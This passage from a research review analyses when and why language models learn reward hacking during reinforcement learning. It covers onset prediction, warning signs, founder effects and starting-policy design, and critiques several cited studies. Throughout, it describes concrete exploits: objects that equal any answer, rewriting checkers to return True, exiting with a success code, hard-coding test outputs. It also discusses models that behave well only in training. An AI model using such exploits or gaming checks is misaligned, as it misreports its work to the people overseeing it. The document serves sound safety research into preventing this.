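How far hacking spreads may depend on the model and the exploits. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen3 models did. Qwen3 still learned to hack in SimHack's environments, perhaps because one loophole worked on every exercise, whereas EleutherAI's problems had 26 types of exploit.

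### Predicting onset with SimHack

Deng and colleagues tested SimHack by fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe, and then predicting onset for the larger model with eight recipes. They compared these predictions with ten runs of the larger model per recipe, none of which they had used in the fitting. The predicted median onset differed from the actual one by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across the recipes was 0.85.

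For comparison, they also used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five. These predictions had an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, worse than the simulator's, which shows how much onset can vary between runs with identical settings.

The 11.3% average error makes SimHack look slightly more accurate than it should. It includes the recipe with the lowest learning rate, on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because most runs on that recipe never reached onset, and Deng and colleagues record such runs as having onset at the last step. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

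The researchers then designed several exercise orders by hand, selected four that the simulator, SimHack, predicted would delay hacking, and tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders, and the share of correct, honest solutions before it began was 4.7% higher in relative terms. One of the baselines was the easy-to-hard order, which made hacking start earlier, so the delay compared with a random order alone may be smaller.

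SimHack still depends on the starting policy. To estimate the initial probabilities for the run_tests() loophole, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each exercise. This came to about a million responses, as many as 4,000 training steps would use. The simulator also needs earlier runs in the same environment, so it cannot predict when an exploit that nobody has yet seen will start.

### Estimating rates too small to count

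EleutherAI used importance sampling to estimate rare hacking rates. It fine-tuned a copy of the model to write exploits, then started the original model's responses with the opening words of the copy's reasoning. Each exploit that follows an opening y is weighted by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the original model would write y and q(y) is the probability that the copy would. If p(y) is 1 in a million and q(y) is 1 in 100, each exploit counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

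The researchers tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning gradually taught it to exploit coding problems, and compared the estimates with direct counts.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

An estimate can exceed 100% when a few exploits have very large weights. The early errors matter more for forecasting. At 256 responses per step, the counted rate at checkpoint 1 implies a median wait of 9 steps for the first exploit, while the estimated rate implies about 900,000 steps.

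The method started responses with reasoning about how to cheat, but most early exploits seemed accidental, so it missed the most common way they arose. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7% and the estimates had become more accurate.

Newer methods steer the whole model instead of supplying an opening. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected their estimates for the shift. These estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples, for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000.

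Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights and estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. With an error that large, a predicted wait of 100 steps could actually be anywhere from about 6 to 1,600. Neither group tested its method on reward hacking.

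### Warning signs during training

Another approach is to look for signs of hacking during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer.

At each checkpoint, the model was given a fixed set of wrong programs that passed the tests. For each program, it answered whether the program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The overall score, called PRIME after the paper's title, was the share of programs on which the model earned at least 4 on all three questions.

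The score crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began near step 164. Sustained hacking means a hacking rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations. The 0.35 threshold was chosen to describe the curves, but nearby thresholds gave the same order.

The score also helped predict later hacking among checkpoints with similar current hacking rates. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with low scores averaged a 5% hacking rate 20 steps later, while those with high scores averaged 37%. Low-scoring checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time averaged only 25% after another 20 steps.

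The warning comes before hacking is widespread, but not before the first exploit. In one example, the model used the always-equal object at step 40 and treated it as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the solution was wrong but would pass. This matches EleutherAI's finding that early exploits often look accidental.

Simple exploits may appear without such a warning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same environment reached a PRIME score of only 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time. But models of about that size learned to exploit Lyu and colleagues' judges and the hidden word "silver", and neither exploit requires understanding how the reward works.

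A model can also have a low hacking rate after it has learned an exploit. Beigi and colleagues trained a model that hacked 40% of the time for 80 steps on a complete set of tests. Its hacking rate fell to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the loopholes, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The remaining 3% of hacks may explain part of this speed, because the model did not have to rediscover the exploit.

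### When the starting rate is enough

If each reward has a roughly fixed effect, onset time depends on the number of rewards the exploit earns per step at the start, multiplied by how far each one moves the policy. For example, two policies might each be trained with 256 responses per step and a test that always accepts the exploit. The first initially hacks 2% of the time, and each reward raises its log-odds of hacking by 0.004. The second initially hacks 1% of the time, but each reward raises its log-odds by 0.01. Onset takes about 1/(δNp) steps, where δ is the log-odds increase per reward, N is the number of responses per step, and p is the initial hacking rate. The second policy therefore reaches onset in about 39 steps and the first in about 49, even though the second hacked less at the start.

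This would reconcile most of the results. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits under one set of training settings, with starting rates that differed more than tenfold. The starting rates of Prime Intellect's words differed about 500-fold. The effect of each reward varied less than the starting rates did, so the starting rate was informative. Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate and the order of the exercises, which affect how much each reward changes the policy and how far hacking spreads. In their runs, the starting rate alone was a poor guide to how soon an exploit would take over.

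The starting rate matters most when an exploit is so rare that the run will probably never sample it. A higher learning rate cannot speed up an exploit that has earned no reward. Only sampling more responses, training for longer or making the exploit more common would make onset more likely. For starting rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the predictions depend heavily on which growth model is right. None of these experiments measured an exploit's starting rate in that range and then followed the exploit to onset.

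## Founder effects in language models

How often a model uses an exploit at the start of reinforcement learning affects how soon the exploit takes over, and may also affect which behaviour the run ends with. The equivalent of a biological founder effect would be a difference in behaviour between two starting policies that remains after both have trained on the same reward. If more training removes the difference, the choice of starting policy only caused a delay.

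### Why the more common behaviour pulls ahead

In the replicator equation, two behaviours with the same reward keep their original ratio. Ordinary gradient ascent changes it. If each behaviour i has its own logit η_i, probability p_i and reward r_i, and r̄ is the average reward, then

dη_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

The factor p_i appears because training can adjust a behaviour only when the policy samples it. The natural gradient cancels this factor.

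Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results about this rule (their Proposition 2.1), assuming that the rewards are not all equal:

- Every behaviour that earns less than the highest reward eventually disappears.
- If two behaviours both earn the highest reward and one starts out more common, the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps rising.

The second result has a short proof, which comes from Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's traits before reinforcement learning shape what it learns. Let a and b be the two behaviours, with a more common, and let r* be their reward. The logarithm of p_a/p_b is η_a − η_b, so

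d ln(p_a/p_b)/dt = (r* − r̄)(p_a − p_b)

The first factor is positive as long as any worse behaviour remains, and the second is positive because *a* is more common. The ratio therefore rises, and it keeps rising because each increase keeps *a* more common.

To prove the first result, Barzdukas and colleagues use the variable v_i = e^(−η_i). If Z is the sum of e^(η_j) over all behaviours, the rule becomes dv_i/dt = −(r_i − r̄)/Z. For a worse behaviour k, the gap v_k − v_a grows at a rate of (r* − r_k)/Z. Most of their proof shows that this gap grows without limit. Since v_a never increases and p_k/p_a = v_a/v_k, behaviour k then disappears.

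They leave open whether the rarer of two equally good behaviours also disappears, but in this model it does. The changes in the logits always sum to zero, so the product of all the v's is constant. As v_k grows without limit, the v of at least one highest-reward behaviour must fall to zero. The gaps between the v's of the highest-reward behaviours never change, so only the smallest can reach zero, and it belongs to the most common of these behaviours. Unless there is an exact tie for most common, that behaviour's share approaches 100%.

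Suppose two exploits both earn 1 and start at 10% and 5% of responses, while the other 85% fail and earn 0. The replicator equation keeps their ratio at 2 to 1. Ordinary gradient ascent also scales each response's update by its current probability, so the ratio grows to about 7 to 1 by the time failures have fallen to 10%, and 22 to 1 when they reach 1%. These figures are only a guide, because language models share parameters between behaviours and use optimizers that rescale the gradient. But Lyu and colleagues measured onset times that were inversely proportional to exposure, which fits a rule with this extra factor.

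### Honest work at 0.8, hacking at 1

Geodesic uses the same rule to model a policy that can work honestly, hack or fail. The average reward is 0.8 for honest work, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, 1 for hacking, which always succeeds, and 0 for failing. If honest work and hacking start out equally common, the policy learns to hack. If hacking starts out much rarer, the policy learns honest work first, but further training shifts it towards hacking, because hacking's average reward is still 0.2 higher.

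The table applies the rule to policies that start with 20% honest work. Time is in units of one divided by the learning rate.

| Hacking at the start | Time until hacking overtakes honest work | The same under the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 3.5 |
| 2% | about 950 | 11.5 |
| 0.2% | about 128,000 | 23 |

In the middle row, honest work makes up half of responses by time 4 and 94% by time 22. Hacking drops to about 0.6% and then slowly rises. A developer who stopped at time 500 would see less than 1% hacking and might think the problem had gone away.

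In this model, hacking always becomes dominant eventually, so a low starting share only delays it. But making hacking ten times rarer at the start can lengthen the delay more than a hundredfold, because a rare exploit is reinforced only weakly and becomes rarer still as honest work grows more common. A training run of fixed length could therefore end before hacking becomes dominant.

The model also averages over all tasks. If honest work always fails on the same fifth of tasks, only hacking is rewarded on them, and the delay would probably be much shorter.

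### Small batches and chance

The equations describe the average update, but a real update depends on which responses the policy samples. If two exploits earn the same reward and each makes up 5% of responses, a batch of 16 has a 51% chance of containing exactly one of them, and the update then reinforces only that one. In a batch of 256, both almost always appear.

Geodesic simulated this with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Runs that began with equal shares of two equally rewarded actions ended with very different mixtures of them. The final mixtures varied more with small batches and a high learning rate, because chance differences early in a run then had more effect on what the policy sampled next.

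Chance also affected the outcome in the honest-work model. Some starting policies that learned honest work under the average update learned to hack in a fraction of the simulated runs, because they sampled a few hacks early. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a starting policy is safe. Geodesic presents these results as a source of intuition and has not shown that large language models behave the same way.

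### Hacking examples in fine-tuning data

Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of adding a few hacks to a starting policy, using eight open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they applied GRPO directly, with 32 problems per batch and eight responses per problem, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack.

They then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on o4-mini's solutions described earlier, of which roughly 190 (1.2%) were hacks. In the susceptible models, hacking rose sharply within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the time when it always chose the most likely token and 85% with ordinary sampling.

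Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so the researchers repeated the process with the hacks removed from the data. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout, and the model came to solve about 78% of the problems legitimately. The hacking in the original run therefore depended on the 190 or so examples that were removed.

The effect varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked even after the same fine-tuning, and hacking rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that size, architecture and pretraining data all contribute to these differences, but eight models are too few to separate the causes.

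The examples may also have determined which exploit the model used. Some of o4-mini's hacks rewrote the checking function so that it always returned True, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this in more than 99.9% of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without the examples, always changed the target number to one it could reach. This comparison is only suggestive because the two Qwen models are different. Fine-tuning one model on two different sets of hacks would be a better test.

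Hacking also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the models saw up to three tests per exercise. Another language model then looked for hacks, meaning solutions that copied the expected outputs or returned a constant. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B was at 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10–14%.

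These figures are approximate, since the monitoring model agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers. Even so, the models learned more than one exploit, since they overwrote the checker in training and hard-coded answers on HumanEval. A few fine-tuning examples of an exploit can therefore affect tasks that those examples never covered.

### Hacks described in documents and prompts

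A model can also learn about an exploit without seeing anyone use it. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking leads to wider misalignment. They taught models about particular hacks either by training them on synthetic documents that described the hacks, such as invented news articles and blog posts, or by describing the hacks in the prompt.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated both methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They used two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion). The roughly 70,000 documents covered three hacks, including an object that equals any expected answer and a command that ends the program with a success code.

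After this training, the models mentioned the hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%. Their behaviour changed much less. Without hints, the original models never hacked coding problems, and the trained models did so extremely rarely.

The researchers then trained each model on programming-contest problems, using two random seeds and a prompt that didn't mention hacks. Both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did. In separate runs, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models then learned to hack at most of the KL penalty strengths tested.

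A tiny initial tendency to hack was enough for hacking to take over in the Olmo models. The GPT-OSS models also had knowledge of the hacks, so knowledge alone does not predict whether hacking will take over. However, the Olmo models were trained on the documents before instruction tuning, while the GPT-OSS models were trained on them after OpenAI had finished post-training. Either the model family or the order of training could explain the difference in results.

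### Differences between model families

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models from two families, GPT-OSS and Qwen3, on 371 examples of 13 exploit types from its testbed, djinn, and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used an exploit about 25% of the time, while Qwen3-32B did so less than 5% of the time.

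The two models were therefore about equally able to hack but differed at least fivefold in how often they did so unprompted. This difference may help explain why EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs with smaller Qwen3 models made so little progress towards hacking. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts at the task that were faulty but passed incomplete tests.

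GPT-OSS hacked more readily than Qwen3 in this experiment, and less readily than Olmo when Golechha and colleagues taught the hacks only through documents. These results are compatible, but they do not establish a ranking of the three families, because the two experiments used different exploits and taught them in different ways.

An exploit that is missing from early samples can still become common. In a later fine-tuning experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, EleutherAI found no examples of four exploit types at the first three checkpoints it sampled. By the last checkpoint, the model used them on 44% of the problems designed for them, even though its training examples contained only other types.

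### Habits from pretraining

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit even if the reward does not favour it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the model was trained with correct rewards.

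Random rewards cannot select better answers. According to *Spurious Rewards*, GRPO has a bias that amplifies behaviours the model already strongly prefers. The abstract of the earlier version attributes this bias to clipping, which restrains increases in rare tokens more than in common ones. Qwen 2.5's preferred behaviour was to write solutions in the style of Python code without running them. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of such solutions rose from about 65% to more than 90%. Accuracy rose because these solutions were correct more often than others. Llama and OLMo models did not benefit in the same way.

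Later work disputes the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contamination, meaning Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that the training activates memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. If contamination explains the gain in accuracy, that gain is poor evidence of better reasoning. The separate increase in code-style solutions is what resembles a founder effect. None of these papers tested whether an exploit could spread in the same way.

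The exact contents of Qwen's pretraining data are not public. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models on open datasets. Three of these contained math solutions, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used two different styles of Python, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct answers.

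Within one pass through the problems, a model usually settled on a single format, though not always the one that was most common at the start. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. In most runs, the model settled on the format that had the highest accuracy at the start.

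The softmax rule can produce either outcome. With these shares, and assuming all other responses fail, the more common format gets the larger update only if its accuracy is at least 92% of the rarer format's.

When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format. It ended up less accurate than the first model and got worse near the end of the run. Something other than the starting shares and accuracies must have affected the outcome. Repetition in pretraining may have made the format easier to reinforce, which counting solutions would not reveal.

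The format a model settled on also depended on its size. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets settled on TinyGSM, while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data settled on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. The researchers suggest that the larger model was better at solving problems in words.

### Behaviours that arrive together

A starting policy may lack a useful combination of behaviours even if it has each part. In the Alice and Bob experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning on A questions selected Alice, who refused B questions. Barzdukas and colleagues repeated it with other models, averaging over five runs for each:

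| Model | Accuracy on A before and after | Accuracy on B before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |

The larger Gemma model failed on B as completely as the small one, so greater ability did not help. The fine-tuning data contained no character who answered both kinds of question, and training on A did not push the model to create one. More training on A would not fix this, because refusing B questions does not reduce the reward.

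The link can involve the language of the model's reasoning instead of a name. In another version, the model answered B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese and refused them when it reasoned in English, and it did the reverse on A questions. Reinforcement learning on B raised the share of Chinese reasoning from 42% to 97% on B and from 40% to 95% on A, although the reward checked only the final answer. Accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.

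Geodesic applies the same idea to a model's motives. Suppose one motive leads a model to do tasks properly everywhere and another leads it to do so only in training. Both earn the same reward, so the one that starts out more common becomes even more common. Training scores are the same either way, and the difference shows up only in new situations. This is a calculation about an imagined model, but the experiments with Alice, Bob and reasoning language show that a real model can behave similarly if its fine-tuning has created the link.

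### Early lock-in

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied models that settled on an exploit before finding the intended solution. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small maze-like tests, into text. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on these tests, using GRPO with groups of four.

In a test called Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping on and off the same arrow. Models of every size settled into this loop. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned about 22 points of reward while their true score ended near zero. Before training, the models had scored poorly on both measures.

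Çağatan and Zhao explain this as a failure of exploration. The models are good enough to find the nearest reward at once, so they settle on the loop and never sample a full lap. An entropy bonus made no difference at a weight of 0.01 and made the output incoherent at 0.1. In another test, which penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe route but did not prevent it. Giving the model a longer record of its own moves did not help either.

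The loop might persist even if the policy sometimes sampled a lap. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the maximum reward in Boat Race is about 50, but a much larger Qwen3 model that completed laps averaged only 24 in episodes of 50 steps. If laps earn hardly more reward than the loop, training would do little to favour them. Boat Race would then be closer to a choice between almost equally rewarded behaviours than to a search for a much better one.

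Chance seems to have determined the outcome of a third test, in which the agent must reach a goal on an island. Smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and its step penalties sooner. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal reliably.

### Which differences last

The best way to tell a founder effect from a delay is to change the starting model, keep everything else the same and train long enough to see whether the results converge. Khalifa and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, varying the share of hacks in those examples, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

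| Model | Hacking rate reached with 5% hacks | With 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

A larger starting share of hacks led to earlier hacking in all three models. In Llama, this was the only lasting effect, so a smaller share only delayed hacking. In Qwen2.5-3B, a large gap remained when the run ended. This gap could be a founder effect or a delay longer than the run, like those in the honest-work model.

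Prompts can also delay hacking. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with six different instructions about hacking. The model learned to hack with all six, soonest when the prompt asked it to and latest when the prompt told it not to.

Reinforcement learning can quickly eliminate even a model's most common policy if another policy gets more reward. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of three policies, each of which answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones. The cutoff was 2024 in 80% of the examples, 2025 in 15% and 2026 in 5%. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions raised the 2025 policy to 81% of responses, and further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy to 96%. The model never answered questions labelled 2027, because none of the three policies did.

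This experiment also roughly tests Proposition 2.1. The 2025 and 2026 policies earned the same reward on 2025 questions and began in a ratio of about 3 to 1. If that ratio had stayed fixed, the 2025 policy could not have exceeded 75%. It reached 81%, which suggests that the more common policy grew relative to the other, but the evidence is slight because the shares after fine-tuning may have differed from those in the examples.

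The rule predicts that a much longer first stage would have made the 2026 policy rarer, and so made the second change slower. A behaviour that makes no difference to the current reward can therefore disappear before it becomes useful for a later task. A KL penalty can help preserve such behaviours. When Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues raised its weight from 0.001 to 0.01, their model kept some solutions in ordinary language and reached about the same accuracy. The penalty would preserve a rare exploit in the same way.

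The pattern resembles the one in Travisano's bacteria, whose fitness converged more than their cell size. Training tends to remove differences that affect reward, if the policy samples the higher-reward behaviour often enough. Differences that do not affect reward, such as which of two equally effective exploits a model uses, can last or grow. The starting policy is therefore a better guide to which of those exploits a long run will favour than to whether the run will end in reward hacking.

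## Whether a narrower starting policy hacks less

The starting policy affects which exploits a model learns, so developers could try to change it before reinforcement learning begins. They could narrow the whole policy, hoping to remove exploits along with other unusual responses, or make particular exploits rarer and leave the rest of the policy varied.

### Fewer exploits or fewer rivals

A narrower starting policy may hack less because it produces exploits more rarely, so they take longer to appear, perhaps longer than the run lasts. If this is the main effect, narrow policies should hack later, and sampling more responses or training for longer should remove much of the difference.

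A narrower starting policy may not hack less, because narrowing removes honest solutions as well as exploits, and an exploit gets a larger advantage when few other outputs pass. If this effect dominates, narrow policies should hack sooner, mainly on hard problems where few approaches work.

The replicator equation for GRPO shows how the two effects trade off. If an exploit always passes and makes up a share p of responses, and the overall pass rate is q, its initial growth rate is

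p√((1 − q)/q)

When q is small, this is close to p/√q. Narrowing that cuts the pass rate 100-fold therefore slows the exploit only if it also makes the exploit more than ten times rarer.

| Starting policy | Honest success | Exploit | Exploit's initial growth rate | Exploit's share of passing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 20% | 1% | 0.0194 | 4.8% |
| Both ten times rarer | 2% | 0.1% | 0.0068 | 4.8% |
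| Only the exploit ten times rarer | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0020 | 0.5% |
| Only honest success ten times rarer | 2% | 1% | 0.0569 | 33% |

The exploit's share levels off at the value in the last column once failures disappear. Making both kinds of success ten times rarer slows the exploit by a factor of only 2.8 and leaves its final share unchanged, whereas making only the exploit rarer slows it by a factor of almost 10.

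A second argument against narrowing applies when a learned reward model supplies the score, which then combines real quality and error. If the standard deviation among responses is 1 for quality and 0.5 for error, errors account for 20% of the variance in reward. If narrowing reduces these figures to 0.2 and 0.3, errors account for 69%. GRPO's normalization scales the small differences back up, so the policy learns mostly from errors. This argument requires narrowing to reduce differences in quality proportionally more than differences in error. If similar responses get similar errors, the errors largely cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

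### A test with three DPO checkpoints

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative preference tuning leads to more reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference comparisons, using three values of β. They call a larger β more conservative because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

They then trained each checkpoint online, using grade-school math problems as prompts. The reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback. The true goal was accuracy on the math problems.

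The researchers measured hacking by dividing reward and accuracy by their starting values and subtracting the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. If reward rises by 50% and accuracy by 10%, this gap is 0.4. Cumulative damage is the area under the gap curve, counting only periods when the gap is positive.

| β | Cumulative damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
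| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

According to Sahoo and colleagues, a high β lowers the policy's entropy, so its responses concentrate in a small region where the reward models disagree, and online training exploits that disagreement. This is a version of the second argument against narrowing.

### Does entropy explain the difference?

The three checkpoints had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, so differences in entropy can't easily explain a nearly fivefold difference in damage. As written, the entropy formula also averages over the tokens of the test questions, not the responses, so it may be a poor measure of how varied the responses were. During online training, entropy rose by about 0.0025 for the highest-β policy and fell by about 0.004 for the lowest-β policy, so the more conservative policy did not collapse.

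As β rose, the responses' average distance from the reward models' training data also fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, whereas part of the explanation requires it to rise. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that low response diversity itself increases disagreement, but they give no figures for diversity.

Their theory does not settle the matter either. The main text states that entropy never rises with β, while the appendix derives that it never falls. The derivation also leaves out the reference policy's contribution to entropy. With that term included, the change in entropy H is

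dH/dβ = Var(r)/β³ + Cov(r, ln π_ref)/β²

where r is the reward implied by the preferences and both averages are over the tuned policy. The first term is never negative, but the second is negative if higher-reward responses are less likely under the reference model.

Entropy can therefore rise or fall as β increases. A high β keeps the policy close to the reference model, which does not necessarily make it narrow. Suppose the reference model gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer one scores one point higher. At β = 0.1, the tuned policy nearly always gives the higher-scoring response, and its entropy is close to zero. At β = 0.455, it gives each response half the time, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. As β grows very large, the policy returns to 90% and 10%, and entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

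The damage measure also has problems. The gap was negative for most of the training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than reward relative to the start. At the lowest β it reached −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula prevents division by zero by adding only about 0.00000012 to the denominator, and an accuracy of 36% divided by that number is 3 million. If this is what happened, any correct answers made the gap hugely negative, the damage total left out those periods, and the figure of 31.1 is not comparable with the other two.

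Three conditions are also too few for the claimed statistical significance. Even if β had no effect, damage would increase with every increase in β one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation cannot have a p-value below 0.05. The paper reports no repeated runs. Its recommendation to keep β below about 1.08 comes from fitting a curve with three parameters to three points.

The online runs also differed in how strongly they penalized drift from their own DPO checkpoints. The penalty's coefficient was proportional to β, so the same amount of drift incurred a penalty 7.7 times as large in the highest-β run as in the lowest. One would expect a stronger penalty to reduce hacking, so this difference does not explain the result, but it keeps the runs from isolating the effect of the starting checkpoint.

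The remaining observation comes from one run per setting, where the checkpoint with the highest β had the most disagreement among reward models and the highest reported damage. It justifies repeating the experiment with several seeds, the same online penalty and published accuracies. But it is very weak evidence about narrowness, because the only measure of narrowness with published values barely changed.

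*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares two starting policies, fine-tuned on different data mixtures, whose accepted responses were 56% and 61% hacks. After GRPO, hacks made up 98% and 99.5% of accepted responses, and the share of correct responses had fallen from about 30% to 2.2% and 0.5%. This comparison is also limited because both policies already hacked often, so it does not show what happens when exploits start out rare. Another limitation, according to the paper, is that changing the mixture changes how the model responds to updates as well as the starting share of hacks.

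### Documents about reward hacking

Instead of narrowing a policy, developers can try to change its disposition to hack. Hu, Wright and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), using two sets of synthetic documents. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as always hacking rewards when it can, and the other as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of hacks.

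The table gives hacking rates after training on each set. The first two rows come from tasks that encouraged shortcuts, such as writing a misleadingly positive product review. The third row shows how often the model tried to overwrite a test function after some reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer's format.

| Model and test | No documents | "Claude always hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
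|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series, shortcuts | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku, shortcuts | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku, test overwriting | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The documents moved both models in the intended direction, though in some smaller models one of the two sets of documents did not. The protective effect was modest. At 256 responses per step, lowering the rate of test overwriting from 0.02% to 0.01% would lengthen the median wait for a first attempt from 14 steps to 27. With rates this low, the difference could also be due to chance.

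The researchers then gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Test overwriting fell to about zero in every case. On the shortcut tasks, models that had read the "never hacks" documents still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised fine-tuning.

None of that training was meant to reward hacking, but in a further experiment the researchers fine-tuned models to be helpful and then rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All the models came to hack more. Those trained on the "always hacks" documents also reasoned about maximizing reward much more often than the others. The documents therefore had a lasting effect on reasoning, but the experiment gives little evidence that training on documents about an honest model prevents hacking once hacks are rewarded.

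The "never hacks" documents also had the unwanted effect of making the largest model reason about reward more often, in 2.2% of responses rather than 0.5%. The figure for the "always hacks" documents was 7.3%. Hu and colleagues think the "never hacks" documents had this effect because some of them describe following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward.

Later studies used similar documents to change a model's wider alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding positive documents about AI only during the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and that the method lowered average capability scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training, and that aligned and misaligned documents led to similar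 scores on more realistic tests. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on documents led a model to believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, but hacking still led to wider misalignment.

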